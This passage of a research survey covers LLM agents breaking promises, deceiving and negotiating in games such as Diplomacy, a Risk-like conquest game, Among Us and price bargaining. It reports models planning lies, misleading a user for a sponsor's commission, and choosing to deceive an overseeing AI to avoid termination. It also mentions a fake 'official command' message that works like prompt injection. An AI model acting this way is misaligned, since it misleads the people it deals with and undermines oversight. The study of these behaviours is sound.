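*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, provides the broadest count of how often models depart from an announced action. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games with groups of three to five. The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them, and covered every possible combination. For example, a prompt might tell a model that it and the others had each publicly announced they would give five tokens to a shared pool. The model then chose what to do. On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases. The rate was 29% for the smallest Qwen model and between 54% and 68% for the other eight.

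A model whose choices didn't depend on its announcements would still depart from them in 66.7% of cases, if every announcement were equally common. That is the average of one-half, for the three games with two options, and five-sixths, for the three with six. GPT-5 Mini's rate was 66.7% in groups of every size, and GPT-5 (63.9%) and Gemini 3 Flash (68.2%) were close to it. The simplest reading is that these models chose roughly as they would have if nobody had mentioned a promise. Such promises are unreliable, but these rates aren't evidence that the models tried to deceive.

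Some broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, everyone loses $5 unless at least one player volunteers, and volunteers forgo a $1 reward. If two players have promised to volunteer, one of them can back out and gain $1 without hurting the others. When the models could gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, they did so 72.9% of the time. In the token game, a broken promise does harm the others. Each of five players starts with five tokens, and the software multiplies the tokens they contribute by 1.5 and divides the total equally. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 7.5. If one player promises to give everything but gives nothing, that player ends up with 11 and the other four with 6. When a profitable breach would harm the group, the models broke their promise 38.4% of the time.

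The companion study also had GPT-5.1 score the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. Reasoning that never mentioned the announcement got the lowest score, and reasoning that discussed matters such as whether the others could observe the breach got the highest. For most models, most scores were low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models usually break promises because they pursue the payoff without reflecting, not because they deliberately deceive. If so, a monitor that searches the reasoning for words like "deceive" would miss most broken promises.

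### Planned lies over ten rounds

The results are different when agents write their own promises. In the repeated games in *When Agents Lie*, agents played in groups of five for ten rounds. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. After each round, the agents saw what each agent had done and gave one another trust scores, which the software added to their contexts for the next round.

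No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. GPT-5.2 broke its promise 96.7% of the time in the restaurant game but only 15.3% of the time in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% of them in the volunteering game. Where models broke promises most often, they had nearly always planned to. In the restaurant game, over 96% of the broken promises of GPT-5.2 and Llama matched a private plan to announce one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises.

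Experience reduced lying in some games but not in others. Claude's agents all lied in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. In the token game, the lying rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude both began at 97% or more and fell below 10%. But GPT-5.2's agents kept lying through all ten rounds of the restaurant game. They also distrusted each other, with trust scores that stayed close to the minimum. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's lying rate rose from 10% to more than 30%.

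Less honest groups can also be more cooperative. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, almost all the agents promised to order the cheap dish in the first round of the restaurant game and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive order. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but their payoff remained $2 throughout. Groups made up only of Llama agents told the truth less often but earned more, almost the full $3. They announced expensive orders and bought cheap ones, breaking 98.4% of their promises.

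The clearest harm came from mixing models that treat promises differently. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 a round, while the others earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama acting as though announcements were commitments, ordering cheaply when the others promised to, while the other two models treated announcements as non-binding. When Llama announced last, with everyone else's promises already in its context, its earnings fell to $0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and to a loss of $0.10 among Claude agents. The gap did not close over ten rounds. It was much smaller in the other games, where an agent that breaks a promise profits less directly from those who believed it. Still, agents from different companies will meet on open networks, and customers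 can't easily find out how their own agent treats promises.

### Scheming with and without instructions

In these games the agents themselves decided whether to deceive. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) compared this with prompting agents to deceive. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all at least a generation behind the leading models by late 2026.

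In an experiment by Pham, one model played Maya, a food blogger in Honolulu, and another played Alex, a tourist who wanted authentic local food. Maya knew that the restaurant Luau was authentic and that another, Coco, was overpriced but paid her a 20% commission. When Pham instructed the models to put commissions first and lie if necessary, most of them steered Alex to Coco nearly every time. Without that instruction, the rates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended Coco in 85% of trials when Alex fully trusted Maya and both could see records of past consultations, but several models rarely recommended it in some other conditions. When a model chose to mislead Alex, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

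The success rate is a poor measure of how gullible Alex is in general, because Alex had no other source of information and had to pick one of the two restaurants. The uninstructed condition was also not entirely neutral, because Pham asked Maya to balance her "business needs" against her reputation and described her as a blogger whom critics accuse of recommending only her sponsors. A model that plays this character convincingly might well recommend the sponsor.

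The second game is more leading still. Pham told a model that insecure code had infected it, that its values no longer matched human ones, and that another AI system would decide whether to deploy or terminate it. In the uninstructed condition the model had to decide for itself "whether to confess or deceive". All four models chose to deceive in every trial. That result shows that they would play the part when the prompt offered it to them. It is weak evidence about what they would do if nobody had put the idea into their contexts. (Longer games such as Diplomacy and Werewolf, which leave agents to work out for themselves whom to deceive, test this better.)

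### Invented payoffs and written reasons

The agents in these experiments had nothing real to lose, because the payoffs are numbers in a prompt and breaking a promise has no consequences beyond those the game specifies. In both studies by Shi and colleagues, the prompt instructs the model to maximise its own outcome and doesn't tell it to be honest, so a model that broke a promise may have been doing exactly what the user asked. In the one-round games, the model hadn't even made the promise itself. This limits the conclusion, but the results are still relevant because a business might give its purchasing agent much the same instruction. The high rates of promise-breaking are best read as a warning about agents told to maximise their own outcome. A developer could easily test whether adding a sentence about keeping promises would lower the rates, and Shi and colleagues list similar tests as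 future work.

A prompt's wording can also suggest the behaviour that researchers are looking for. The planning prompt in *When Agents Lie* asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, and adds that nobody else will see the plan. The final prompt asks for the agent's "ACTUAL" action. A person given these instructions would probably guess that the two answers may differ. The benefits of messages seem to depend less on wording, at least for small models. In an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) told agents that messages were non-binding and to treat them with caution. Messages still made play more stable under three versions of the prompt, though the size of the effect depended on the model and the setting. When the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words,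 the benefit depended entirely on the model.

Models' training data also contains a great deal about these games, so a model may recognise one even when the prompt doesn't name it. Lorè and Heydari left out the name "prisoner's dilemma" so that models would have to work from the payoffs, but they used the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Chupilkin left the numbers out, and Gemini still wrote that it would use "backward induction", the textbook term for reasoning from the last round to the first. One game in the studies by Shi and colleagues kept its usual name, the El Farol Bar. A model that recognises a game may reproduce the textbook recommendation, which is to defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The same model might behave better or worse in an ordinary purchase with the same incentives. The changes that Lorè and colleagues found when they moved a game from a business to a social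 setting suggest that the difference could be large.

The hardest thing to establish is why an agent acted as it did. Low awareness scores, for example, may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for only "brief reasoning". A model that leaves the promise out of a two-sentence explanation may still have taken it into account. Chupilkin warns that the private reasoning in the conflict game is text produced under instructions, not a direct view of a mental state, and Shi and colleagues say much the same about their agents' plans. Those plans can still affect the action, because the software puts the plan back into the context before the agent announces and again before it chooses. A model that planned to lie therefore reads that plan when it decides, which may partly explain why agents followed their plans so closely. A direct test would be to rewrite the plan and see whether the action changes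 with it.

Lorè and colleagues tried a more direct method with two of their small models. They compared the models' internal states after friendly and selfish messages and found a pattern of numbers that distinguished the two. They then removed that pattern each time the model chose an action. In Qwen, removing it at one of the later layers of the network raised switching from 6% to 70%, even though the messages were still in the context. So the pattern affected what the agent did, which written reasoning alone can't establish. But the researchers did not remove a random pattern of the same size for comparison, and doing so might also have disturbed play.

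## How do agents play long games of alliance and deception?

The games in the previous section last ten rounds at most, and the players don't choose whom to deal with. In a long game of conquest, an agent has to find allies, judge how far to trust them and decide when to turn on them. Researchers have tested these skills mainly with the board game Diplomacy, and more recently with a simplified conquest game and with games such as Among Us, in which some players have secret roles.

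### Why Diplomacy is hard

Each of the seven players in Diplomacy commands a European power just before the First World War. A power starts with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres and needs 18 to win outright. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally fails unless a second unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, which is why players need allies.

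Every turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. No rule makes anyone keep an agreement. A player who has promised to support an ally's attack can instead march into the province the ally has just left, and the ally finds out only when everyone's orders take effect.

Chess programs can become very strong by playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this training can find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. There is no such guarantee when players need each other's help, because copies of one program can settle on conventions that people don't share. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report this problem even without messages: a program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy played poorly in games with several people.

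### How Cicero chose its moves and words

Meta's agent Cicero, announced in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planning program. The language model was small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and its training data included 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. Cicero repeated the following steps during each negotiation period.

1. **Predict.** A model trained to imitate people estimated, from the board and the conversation, how likely each player was to give each set of orders. The planner then adjusted these estimates towards orders that would benefit the player concerned.
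2. **Plan.** Cicero chose the orders with the best expected result for itself, given those predictions. It also picked the orders it wanted its partner to give, from among those the partner might plausibly accept.
3. **Write.** The language model wrote a message to fit this pair of plans. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there.
4. **Filter.** Other programs discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would leave Cicero worse off, for instance by revealing an attack to its target.

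Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it submitted the latest version.

The adjustment in the first step has a simple form. If τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitation model gives to an action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is what the action is worth to the player, then the adjusted probability is proportional to

τ(*a*) · e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

The number λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, the imitation model gives a 90% chance of withdrawal and a 10% chance of an attack, and attacking is worth 0.2 more to England than withdrawing. The predicted chance of an attack is then 12% with λ = 1 and 45% with λ = 0.1. Cicero therefore discounted a promise when the player who made it had something to gain from breaking it, without needing a separate component for detecting lies.

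In one test position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and withdrew its fleet and armies. In a second version, England replied that it couldn't trust France, and Cicero predicted an attack and struck first. In a third, England agreed on condition that France vacate two provinces. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because giving up the provinces would have left it too exposed.

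Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people who had not been told that an AI was playing. It scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, which may have helped to hide its mistakes.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The Washington Post called it "adept at negotiation and trickery", as quoted in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). Cicero's design partly supports both descriptions. It based its messages on orders it intended to give when it wrote them, but it could later change its plan without telling its ally. When it chose its own orders, it gave little weight to consistency with what it had said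 (λ was only 0.003). In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted its plan caught 65% of them. The filter that protected Cicero's secrets also made it less likely to warn players before attacking them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between Cicero and 69 human participants, who knew a bot was playing. The participants marked their own lies and flagged incoming messages they suspected were lies. A program compared the moves players promised with the moves they made.

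By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages. People did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. The rates are low because most messages contain no promise about a move. They are also rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance. Still, they don't suggest that Cicero broke specific promises more often than people.

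The participants, however, flagged 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were bad at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages between people that they flagged, only 5 were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. They also lied more often to Cicero (about 5% of messages) than to each other (2%).

Cicero was therefore probably more truthful about its next moves than its reputation suggests. It is harder to say whether keeping quiet about a planned attack while chatting about something else counts as deception. This is ordinary play in Diplomacy, but customers would have reason to complain if their own agent hid its plans from them in the same way.

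### Planning, persuasion and spotting lies

A player can win at Diplomacy by planning better, by persuading others to help, or by detecting their lies. A win rate doesn't show which of these skills led to the wins. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, and the evidence points mostly to planning as the reason.

The researchers had seven copies of Cicero play each other 180 times, with three able to send messages. Depending on the game, these were Cicero's own messages, random messages from old games, or only the parts of messages that concerned moves. The best kind of message gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8.

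To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people for their intended orders before each round of talk and recorded Cicero's plans. A suggestion succeeded if the recipient made the suggested move without having already planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. People succeeded in only 8.6% of their attempts on Cicero, so it was also harder to persuade. It may have been good at rejecting bad suggestions, or it may have ignored good ones.

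Planning and persuasion can't be fully separated, because players can also propose alliances through their moves. Meta built another agent, Diplodocus, for a version of Diplomacy without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a player who noticed that Diplodocus would commit everything to its preferred alliance from the opening, which made "a strong pitch" for that alliance. The player copied a milder version because the original felt too risky.

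### General-purpose models at the Diplomacy board

Cicero needed records of human games and a purpose-built planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that describes the board in text so that ordinary models can play without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Scores combined years of survival, supply centres and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2, an open model from China, with 40.6. The small Gemma 3 came last with 29.4. These models were well behind the leaders by late 2026, and they played only one country against weak opponents, so the scores don't show how current models would do against good human players.

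Much of the models' difficulty was with basic play. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, and many models left their units standing still. When Duffy and colleagues replaced a neutral prompt with one that demanded attacks, Devstral-Small, playing as France, went from winning 3 in 10 games to winning 9 in 10. A few lines of advice changed the results that much, so any ranking of models by their results calls for caution.

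Duffy and colleagues also repeated the test of o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages. With messages, o3's lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Without them it was 3.1 points, and two equally good models would differ by that much only about 2% of the time. They suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. This is plausible, but finding a clear lead only without messages doesn't prove it.

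In a separate test, one power had to win over six others that regarded it as an enemy, all played by the model Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A message disguised as an official command shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best of these methods. This tactic is closer to prompt injection than to persuasion and would probably not have worked on a person.

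Four of the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average, as assessed by a judge model. They kept most promises to stay out of another player's way but broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were beginning to consider what they would give up strategically by keeping a promise. A simpler explanation, which involves no strategy, is that the models had difficulty with support orders and often got them wrong when they tried.

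Messages from small models also differ from those of successful people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed concrete moves and built rapport tended to gain more supply centres. The correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.20), and players with good prospects may have more plans to discuss. Three small models that wrote replies in the same situations offered less reassurance and made fewer personal remarks than people did. Training on human messages narrowed the gap, but the study did not test whether the trained models won more games. *DipLLM* (2025) compared a specially trained language model with Cicero in games without messages, so it did not test persuasion.

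### Cooperate to Compete

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, designed a simpler conquest game based on Risk to make conversation matter more. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions at opposite corners of the map, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border, so information is worth trading.

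On each turn, a player places new troops and may then attack, with dice deciding the result. The player may also open one private conversation of up to eight messages and reinforce another player's territory with up to two troops. Players can therefore offer each other troops as part of a deal, but nothing forces them to keep it.

In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted. Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and accepted more troops from it, then attacked Blue and won on turn 17.

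O'Neill and colleagues had 40 people play 82 games, each against three agents. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The people won 41.5% of their games. When agents then played from the same starting positions without people, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. The average for all the agents was 22.0%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.

The human players bargained harder than the average agent. They promised troops much less often (0.06 promises per deal, compared with 0.38) and seemed less ready to accept a first offer. Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as they did without bargaining hard. It promised even more troops than the average agent and accepted 80% of first offers. Gemini and the human players were both more flexible than the average agent. They talked to more opponents and were readier to attack a player they had negotiated with.

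Gemini 3.1 Pro also kept its agreements most often, at 77.7%, compared with 65.4% for people and 70.2% for the average agent. (The difference between people and the average agent could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract calls people significantly less reliable.) But its private reasoning showed that it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average agent. An agent can mislead a partner about its aims without breaking the terms of a deal, as Yellow did, so a count of broken promises would miss this kind of deception.

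The researchers then changed how one of the four agents played, over 162 starting positions.

| Change to one agent | Win rate | Effect on its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | Deceptive in 21% of negotiations |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | Could neither start nor receive a conversation |
| Told to deal with one opponent | 16.7% | Kept 77% of agreements, up from 71% |
| Told to bargain aggressively | 30.9% | Accepted 52% of first offers, down from 69% |
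| Told to seek troops from others | 30.9% | Obtained promises of troops about twice as often |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Deceptive in 83% of negotiations; kept 62% of agreements |

The second row shows that a player does worse when it is shut out of the conversation and the other three can still talk. It doesn't show that talk helps the group, since each game has only one winner whether or not anyone speaks. The gain from deception came against opponents with ordinary prompts, which may have been easy to fool, and it would have to disappear if all four players deceived equally well.

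The results are also not statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The deceptive agent won about 53 games and the unchanged one 36, but the lowest *p*-value in five such comparisons is 0.013, and the correction requires one below 0.01. The direction of the results is believable, but the experiment should be repeated with more games and with opponents who expect to be deceived.

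### Among Us, Werewolf and hidden roles

Diplomacy players all know that they are rivals, but in social deduction games a few players secretly work against the rest. In Werewolf, for example, hidden werewolves kill a villager each night, and during the day all the players discuss whom to vote out. In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors try to kill them unobserved. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whether to eject a player.

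*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight agents, which produced over a million tokens of meeting talk. Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements by type. Equivocation, or being vague, made up 91.2% of them, as in "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Only 2.2% were falsification, or saying something untrue, such as claiming to have been in the medical bay all along. Another 0.7% were concealment, and the rest could not be classified.

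Deception brought little visible benefit. None of the three types of deception predicted who won, and neither did the amount of talk. Crews won more often when they ejected players. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But an ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting adds statements of all kinds, so at least part of this link is automatic.

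Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the agents were vague because developers train models to avoid outright falsehoods but do less to discourage ambiguity. Their experiment can't confirm this. Every agent used Llama 3.2, an old model that may have been vague because it had lost track of the game. In meetings, 98% of statements were suggestions or instructions such as "Let's all check Electrical next," and both impostors and crewmates made them. A stronger model might lie more, or gain more from lying.

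Detecting deceit is a separate skill from deceiving, and earlier models seem to have been worse at it. According to Milkowski and Weninger, studies of Among Us found that models built for step-by-step reasoning were often good at deceiving and poor at noticing deception, and other researchers saw similar gaps in Werewolf, Avalon and Hoodwinked. In public tournaments that rank models by wins, a model may win as a werewolf because the villagers can't detect lies. Its record as a villager is a better guide to whether it can detect lies itself, so rankings that report each role separately are more informative than a single score.

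### From the game to the job

O'Neill and colleagues found that placing a model in an apparently harmless game was enough to produce deception and betrayal. They argue that the model would refuse to do this if asked directly, and conclude that safety tests must include long interactions between agents as well as direct requests. Outside games, an agent that can remember what each rival believes, and write a plausible story for each, could do the same with competing suppliers. A user could also describe a real negotiation to an agent as a game, and the agent might have no way to tell that it was real.

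However, players of these games have agreed to be deceived, and bluffing at poker doesn't make someone likely to cheat a customer. The prompt in *Cooperate to Compete* stated that only one player could win and that deals were non-binding, and it called the tool for private conversations "collude". As in the smaller games, a model that bluffs may just be following its instructions. Winning also doesn't require constant lying, since Cicero's designers tied its messages to its real plans and it still beat most human players.

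The results so far are strong evidence of what agents can do, but only weak evidence of how often they would do it at work. In *Cooperate to Compete*, one instruction raised the rate of deception from 21% to 83%, so an agent's conduct depends heavily on what its principal asks for. That is reassuring if the principal is honest and worrying otherwise. The 21% is harder to interpret, because nobody told those agents to deceive but the rules allowed it. A useful experiment would keep the game's incentives but present it as suppliers competing for a contract, once with no rule about honesty and once with a clear ban on lying. If the agents still deceived each other under the ban, their deception could no longer be explained as just playing a game.

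## How well do agents negotiate?

A sale can leave both sides better off, whereas a game of Diplomacy has at most one winner, so researchers judge a negotiator by comparing the deal it reached with the deals that were possible. The comparison is exact when the researchers set both sides' limits themselves.

### One bargain and four measures

Suppose a seller needs at least 60 for an item and a buyer will pay at most 100, so the surplus is 40. At a price of 70, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30. At 55, the buyer gains 45 but the seller loses 5, so the seller would have done better by not selling.

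| | Price of 70 | Price of 55 | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seller's share of the surplus | 25% | −12.5% | None |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 75% | 112.5% | None |
| Efficiency: total gain as a percentage of the largest possible | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Irrational: leaves a side worse off than no deal | No | Yes, for the seller | No |

The agreement rate is the percentage of negotiations that end in a deal. A high rate is good only when there is a surplus to divide, and when there is none, the rate should be zero.

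Each measure can mislead by itself. The deal at 55 has perfect efficiency because the seller's loss is the buyer's gain, so an efficient group of agents may still include some that lose their principals' money. An agent's share also looks better if researchers count only completed deals. An agent that takes 70% of the surplus but closes only 60% of possible deals averages 42% overall, which is less than the 47.5% averaged by an agent that takes 50% and closes 95%.

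The total surplus is no longer fixed when the two sides can bargain over several issues. Suppose the same buyer would pay 15 more for delivery tomorrow, which would cost the seller only 5. With fast delivery, the buyer's limit is 115, the seller's is 65 and the surplus is 50. At a price of 80, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 35, so both do better than they did at 70 with slow delivery. That earlier deal, with its surplus of 40, now has an efficiency of 80%. Negotiators call it logrolling when each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it. To find such exchanges, the agents have to reveal something about their priorities, but a buyer that admits fast delivery is worth 15 risks being charged the full 15 for it.

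In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on a problem of this type. Two agents divided some books, hats and balls by chatting in English, and each item was worth a different amount to each agent. The networks first learned to imitate conversations between people and then practised on each other. Some learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. When both agents kept learning during practice, their messages drifted away from English because they were scored only on the deals they reached, so the researchers let only one of the two learn.

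### Deals close, but the shares differ

Today's models write fluent English without special training, and they nearly always close a deal over a single price. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model bargained 1,800 times, and a deal was possible in two-thirds of the cases. The opponent was a program that made and accepted offers by fixed rules. GPT-5.2 put the program's decisions into words but couldn't change them. The models had to infer the program's limit, urgency and temperament, which varied. Every model faced the same situations, so differences in their scores can't come from some having easier opponents.

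The table shows five of the models. The last row shows a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus when it closed | Share over all possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
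| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed 30% concessions | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

In the bargain with a surplus of 40, Claude Opus 4.6 would get about 7 more than Doubao, although Doubao closed slightly more deals. The best models got only about 77% of what an optimal strategy, computed from the program's rules, would have obtained. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did worse than the simple program.

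The models almost never made irrational deals. Of the 13 models, only Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed to a deal when none could meet both sides' limits, in about 1 of 600 cases. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible, but when none was, it sometimes made offers that breached its own limit, and only the other side's refusal prevented a deal.

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, run in the simulator that produced the laptop sale, gives a better idea of which tactics work. Five models from 2025 bargained with one another 15,000 times. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus, 47.2% as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller, and closed the most deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions than any of them. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and took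 the smallest share (24.3%), yet it also closed the fewest deals (86.4%).

As a seller, o3 opened with a high price and then made large concessions, which let it find out how much each buyer would pay. As a buyer, it also pressured some sellers into losses. When no price could suit both sides, sellers facing o3 accepted a loss in 5% of negotiations. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5%, far above its average of 2.3%.

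Bergemann and colleagues found it hard to train an agent to increase both its share of the surplus and the number of deals it closes. They trained two small Qwen models on transcripts of another model bargaining with itself. The models' share roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the number of deals but lost some of the gain in share. The researchers blame the scoring, which didn't distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one. A company that trains an agent to close sales could easily make the same mistake.

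### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents, like good human negotiators, can use what they learn about the other side's priorities. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some trials, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran 100 trials per condition and scored each agent from 0 (no deal) to 1 (its ideal contract).

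Sellers who had the list did slightly worse than sellers who didn't. Their average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyers' rose from 0.650 to 0.719. These averages seem to cover only completed sales, and the percentage of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. If failures count as zero, the sellers' average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyers' stays at about 0.56, so the list probably didn't help buyers much either. The samples are small, so some of the sellers' loss could be chance, but there is no sign of the advantage a skilled negotiator should have gained from the list.

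The sellers' reasoning shows that they understood the list and usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly. They then moved their offers towards those priorities without getting much in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

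Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down, before every offer, one thing it would give up and one thing it would ask for in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both agents did it, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In one case, each agent wrote down a sensible exchange, but the two exchanges conflicted. Logrolling takes coordination over several turns, which agents don't get from writing down their exchanges separately.

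In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues gave some models the correct probabilities for the program's hidden limit, urgency and temperament, updated every round. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the optimal strategy, and 18% for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. But when the researchers told Opus 4.7 the actual values, it did at least as well as the computed optimum. Strong models can therefore exploit a known limit in a price negotiation, but they have more trouble with uncertain information, and perhaps also with information like that in the car sale, where a list of priorities doesn't indicate what price to ask.

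All 13 models got a smaller share in versions of the benchmark where the program's wording reflected its real temperament than in versions where the wording gave little away, though the difference was never more than about 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models conceded too much to a friendly tone and reacted badly to pressure. The effect shrank when they repeated the test with real Amazon products and price histories, probably because the models could rely more on a known market price.

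### When one side has a secret

In many business deals, one side knows something that changes what the deal is worth. Liang and Xu (2026) built a supply-chain version of this problem in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A retailer orders a quantity of goods from a supplier for a single payment. Ordering too little loses sales and ordering too much leaves unsold stock, so the quantity determines how much the two sides can gain in total. Only the retailer knows whether it expects to sell about 80 units or about 40, and it has a reason to claim 40 to pay less. The supplier can protect itself by offering a low payment only with a small order, which a retailer expecting to sell 80 would not want. In theory, the two should agree in the first or second round.

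In the main comparison, nine models each bargained with copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible gains, but took about three rounds on average instead of the theoretical 1.25. In what Liang and Xu describe as a stress test, each round of delay reduced the gains, and efficiency fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in theory. A round between agents takes seconds, so this loss would occur in practice only if something else, such as a manager's approval, slowed each round.

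The weakest models, the oldest in each of the three families, produced irrational contracts, which lose money for one side, in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the best models. Ordinary software could catch these mistakes by calculating the profit before an agent accepts. Liang and Xu deliberately left out this check but recommend it for weaker models. It takes so little work that it makes sense for stronger ones too.

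The division of the gains depended on the model family. When copies of one model bargained with each other, buyers got about 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model was also the weakest seller against the other families, keeping only 27%, even though it was good at creating value. (In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment that the next section describes, stronger agents did get better prices for their owners.)

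The largest influence on the division was a number in the prompt that stated how much each side would lose by waiting. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why patience should matter. Suppose that both sides know everything, and that the buyer's and seller's gains keep a fraction δ_B and δ_S of their value each round. A buyer making an offer needs to give the seller only what the seller would get by waiting a round and making the next offer itself. If *x* is the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and *y* is the seller's share when the seller proposes, then

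*x* = 1 − δ_S · *y* and *y* = 1 − δ_B · *x*,

which gives *x* = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B · δ_S).

If both fractions are 0.9, the buyer gets 53% of the surplus, or about 21 out of 40. If the buyer's fraction drops to 0.4 and the seller's stays at 0.9, the buyer gets 16%, or about 6. In the experiment, the stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu could explain. A company can choose what patience to state regardless of how urgent its purchase is, although the best choice depended on the model and on whether the model represented the buyer or the seller.

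### Agents against people

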